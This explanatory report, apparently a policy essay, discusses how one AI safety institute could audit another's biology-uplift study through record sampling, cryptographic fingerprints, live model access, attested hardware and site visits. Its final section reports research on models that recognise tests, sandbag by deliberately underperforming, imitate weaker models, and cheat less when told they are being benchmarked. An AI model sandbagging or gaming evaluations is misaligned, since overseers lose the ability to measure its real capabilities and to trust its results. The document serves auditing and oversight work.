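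It is harder to judge from the records whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities. Transcripts contain the questions people asked but not the answers a more skilled user would have obtained. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse, although many laboratory problems are visual. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), some of the biology novices already had experience testing models and writing prompts. B needs to decide which kind of user it is worried about before it can judge whether A's effort was adequate.

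### Choosing which transcripts to read

B can and should check all 220 participants' results, because eight excluded successes were enough to undermine the finding. But the model group also produced 5,000 transcripts, and B has time to read only 150.

Suppose that in a share f of the transcripts, something went wrong that made the model less helpful. If B picks one transcript at random, the chance that it is sound is 1 − f. If B picks n of them, the chance that all are sound is about (1 − f)^n, so the chance of finding at least one faulty transcript is about

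1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 2% of 5,000 transcripts are faulty, an auditor who reads a random sample of 150 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.98^150) of seeing at least one faulty transcript. The size of the archive hardly affects the sample needed, which would be about the same for 50,000 transcripts at the same fault rate.

If only 0.5% of transcripts are faulty, the chance of catching the problem falls to 53%. The formula also assumes that B's staff recognise every fault they read. If they notice only half, the chance of catching the 2% problem is about 78%.

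The calculation fails if A chooses the files, because A can pick 150 transcripts from the 4,900 sound ones and leave B no chance of finding a fault. If B chooses, but from a list that omits 90 of the 100 faulty transcripts, B's chance drops to about 26%. If A has edited the faults out of all 100, B will find nothing wrong even by choosing at random from the full list.

Software can help by scanning every transcript. AISI used an automated monitor to look for cheating by models and tested it on cases that people had already identified. AISI still describes its counts as minimums because the monitor may miss some cases. B could run software on all 5,000 transcripts and use its random sample to estimate how much the software missed.

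### Fingerprints deposited before the audit

B can detect later edits to A's records if A deposits fingerprints of them with an outside body in advance. A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single letter in the file changes the fingerprint, and there is no known practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the file's contents, so A can deposit it without giving away secrets.

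A would deposit fingerprints of each day's transcripts, grading sheets and logs while the study was running. During the audit, B would recalculate the fingerprints from the files it received. If a file's fingerprint didn't match the deposited one, A must have changed the file, and if a deposited fingerprint had no corresponding file, A must have withheld that file.

This technique is ready to use and costs little, but A can deposit a false record or leave out an embarrassing one. B could partly guard against missing records by comparing the number of deposited transcripts with the developer's count of conversations.

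Hong and colleagues used a related safeguard to assign people to groups. An independent statistician used numbers from the NIST Randomness Beacon, a public service that publishes random numbers at fixed times, and registered in advance which times to use, so nobody could try several assignments and keep the most convenient one. B could choose its 150 transcripts using a number published after A had deposited the fingerprints, so A would not know in advance which files to clean up.

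### Live access to the model

With live remote access, B's staff can query the model themselves. Their sample led them to the 100 faulty transcripts, in which the model declined about 200 requests, mostly about the hardest step. B sends the same requests to the model with its safeguards off, and it answers nearly all of them. A had left a safety filter on during the study, so the study measured what the protected product would do, not what the model could do if someone got past the filter.

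B still can't tell how large the uplift would have been without the filter, because a novice might not understand the extra answers or be able to use them in the lab. To find out, A or B would have to repeat the study with new participants.

Repeat runs can also reveal a wrong model version. Suppose A's logs show the model scoring 60% on a set of 400 questions, and it scores 71% when B repeats the test. A model's answers vary from run to run, but chance alone would produce a gap this large at most about once in 1,000 times. B is very likely using a different version or different settings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar statistical comparisons to check that the model an auditor examines is the one the company has released.

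Even if A's study was perfect, B still needs to know whether the released product matches what A tested. A developer can add a tool or relax a filter without changing the underlying model, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. B's approval should therefore name the version and settings that A tested, and lapse if they change.

B's specialists can also use live access to try better prompts. If they quickly get correct answers where A's participants got wrong ones, A probably underestimated what a skilled user could do.

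The main weakness is that A controls the connection. A could send B's questions to a different model, much as a drug factory can choose what an inspector sees by video. A might also watch the questions and prepare for later ones. Brundage and colleagues recommend test environments where the audited organisation can neither see nor influence the auditor's tests.

### Attested test runs

Secure hardware could stop A from switching models. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that works as follows:

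1. The developer sends its encrypted model to a sealed part of a computer, and the auditor sends its encrypted questions and test program.
2. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of everything it has received.
3. It runs the test and signs a statement that links the fingerprints to the score, using a key that its owner can't extract.
4. A public log stores the signed statement, so that anyone can check it later.

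Neither side would see the other's files, but B would know that a particular model produced a particular score on a particular test, even if A owned the building.

The prototype is far from able to test the most capable models. It ran a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which had to be compressed to fit. The compressed model produced about two tokens (pieces of words) a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 a second at $0.12 for an uncompressed copy on an ordinary AI chip. It scored 51.4% on a knowledge test, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9%. In a weapons-risk test, a drop like that could make a model look safer than it is.

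Schnabl and colleagues expect AI chips with built-in protection to reduce the extra cost to perhaps five times the normal amount. But those chips could not yet work together securely in groups, which the largest models need. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial of protected chips involving Anthropic and the UK institute. The trial has so far covered only small systems that customers don't use.

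Security is the other obstacle. B has to trust the company that made the hardware, and researchers have found several ways to attack such systems. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought that existing AI chips might not withstand attacks by a well-resourced government. This matters less between Britain and Canada than between the United States and China.

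Attestation would also cover only part of A's study. The hardware could sign each answer a participant received to prove which model gave it, but it couldn't show whether the participant's work met the standard or whether the grader was fair.

### A visit

Finally, B's inspectors visit A's institute, where they can open any file, interview staff in private and test the model with questions they have brought. In the project index, they find a pilot study that the report omitted. Six of 15 people succeeded with the model and two of 15 without it, an uplift of 27 percentage points. The pilot is too small to establish that the model helped, since the confidence interval runs from about −4 to +57 points, but A should have disclosed it.

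One of the testers explains why the results were so different. In the pilot, people spent a day learning to use the model. Managers then cut the training because the developer was about to release the model and wanted an answer. The inspectors might have found the schedule in the files, but they needed the interview to learn the reason for it. They have found both pressure on the staff and a weak attempt to draw out the model's abilities.

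The inspectors' own questions are useful because A couldn't have prepared for them. If the model does much better on these than on A's questions, A may have chosen its questions badly or used poor prompts.

Scher and Thiergart consider interviews and whistleblower programmes likely to be effective, partly because other fields have long used them. They also need no new technology. But employees may be afraid to speak, and A could coach them beforehand, so interviews in which nobody reports a problem are weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

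Each column in this table includes the access in the columns before it:

| Fault | Report alone | Full records | Live remote access | Visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic errors | Yes, if A gives the counts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dropped results | Only if the totals don't match | Yes, if the records are complete | No further help | Yes, if the files are on site |
| Lenient grading | No | Yes, if A kept the original evidence | No further help | Yes, and inspectors can question the grader |
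| Too little effort to draw out abilities | Partly, from A's description | Partly, from the transcripts | Yes, if B gets better answers | Yes, and staff can explain the reason |
| Wrong model version | Only if A names it | Usually, from the logs | Yes, if A hasn't switched models | Yes, with the same condition |
| Safeguards left on | Only if A discloses it | Usually, from settings and refusals | Yes | Yes |
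| Pressure on staff | No | Occasionally, from messages | Occasionally, in a video interview | Sometimes, in a private interview |

In this example, B gains the most from the full records, which it could receive without a visit. A visit adds most when B doubts that the records are complete.

### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit can give. They designed the levels for private auditors examining AI companies, but governments could adapt them for national institutes. The readiness dates are their estimates from January 2026.

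| Level | Time | Access | What it could miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Use of several model versions with safety filters on or off, and some internal documents | Abilities that are hard to draw out, and any deliberate concealment | Possible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of training and test logs, records of decisions, and interviews across the company | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
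| AAL-3, high | Several years | The model's internal workings, all relevant staff, and authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027, with enough investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice, and tests of the hardware | Entirely new ways of cheating | Possibly late 2027, with enough investment |

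By one very uncertain estimate, an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year.

If B had only live access and a few documents, its audit would be close to AAL-1, and it would have to take much of what A told it on trust. Adding full records and interviews would bring the audit closer to AAL-2, at which auditors repeat some of the original tests and can detect cherry-picked results. But AAL-2 auditors assume that nobody is actively deceiving them, which may be reasonable between allies. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 may be necessary for agreements between the United States and China. A government would have to open its institute to an extraordinary degree to allow that.

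They also say that if a company withholds access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about what is missing, as financial auditors already do. In the invented example, if A refused to release the pilot study, B would treat the finding of no meaningful uplift as unsupported.

Company audits may soon produce methods for protecting secrets and keeping test records that institutes could also use. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with standards for internal controls to follow in January. These auditors will examine companies, so B would gain no right to enter A's institute.

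### Records that are themselves dangerous

A's stand-in procedure is harmless, so the institute can share participants' results and the grading sheets. The transcripts are riskier to share, because the model may have given a dangerous answer if a participant asked an unrelated question while the safeguards were off. Tests of weapons knowledge are even harder, because almost every question and answer may be sensitive.

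McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave such details out of public reports and give them to an independent third party, such as a national institute, which would confirm in the report that it had seen them. This doesn't work when the national institute is the organisation under audit. A third country's institute could do this instead, but B would have to trust that country's judgement and A would have to trust it with the secrets.

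B could also have managed access at A's institute, or run software on A's computers that returned only totals, such as the number of refusals, missing files and changed grades. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise material too sensitive to share. Totals and summaries would let B check procedures and arithmetic, but not whether the model's dangerous answers were correct.

UK AISI mentions contamination as a second reason for keeping test material secret. If questions leak into a model's training data, the model may score well from memory, and the test will no longer measure its ability. A could therefore be reluctant to show its best questions even to a close ally. It might show B a set it no longer uses, but B would then be checking an old test.

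### Models that suspect a test

Even with complete and honest records, an auditor may reach the wrong conclusion if the model behaved differently because it recognised the test. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, describes how models can adjust their answers to look less dangerous. Deliberately doing badly on a test of ability is called sandbagging. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported that Chinese models' awareness of tests had risen within months from almost nothing to near the level of American models.

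Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas models trying to look safe would be expected to do better. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially. A false description moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one.

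A small experiment with a newer model had a different result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, telling the model that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed (53% instead of 57%). The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Neither study measured whether models hide dangerous knowledge, but both found that a sentence about the purpose of a test can change the outcome.

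In the invented study, B could confirm every date, grade and model version and still accept a figure that was too low. If the model gave a participant poor advice, the transcript wouldn't show whether it lacked the knowledge or withheld it. A controlled study may be less vulnerable to this problem than a question set, because ordinary people's messy requests over several weeks look more like real use, but nobody seems to have tested this directly.

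B could repeat some requests with different wording, removing any hint of a test or giving a false purpose, and see whether the answers improve. If they did, A's result would be unreliable, but if they didn't, B would have ruled out only the cues it had thought of. Brundage and colleagues include a search for sandbagging at AAL-2, using access to the model's internal workings. The developer, not A's institute, would normally control that access.

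*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of December 2025* covers research comparing ways to audit models for sandbagging, and notes that leading models can already imitate the performance of weaker ones. A sandbagging model's score could therefore look ordinary. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, expects sandbagging to become harder to detect as more capable models get better at hiding that they have recognised a test. Repeating A's test would not necessarily help B, because the model might recognise the test again and score just as low.
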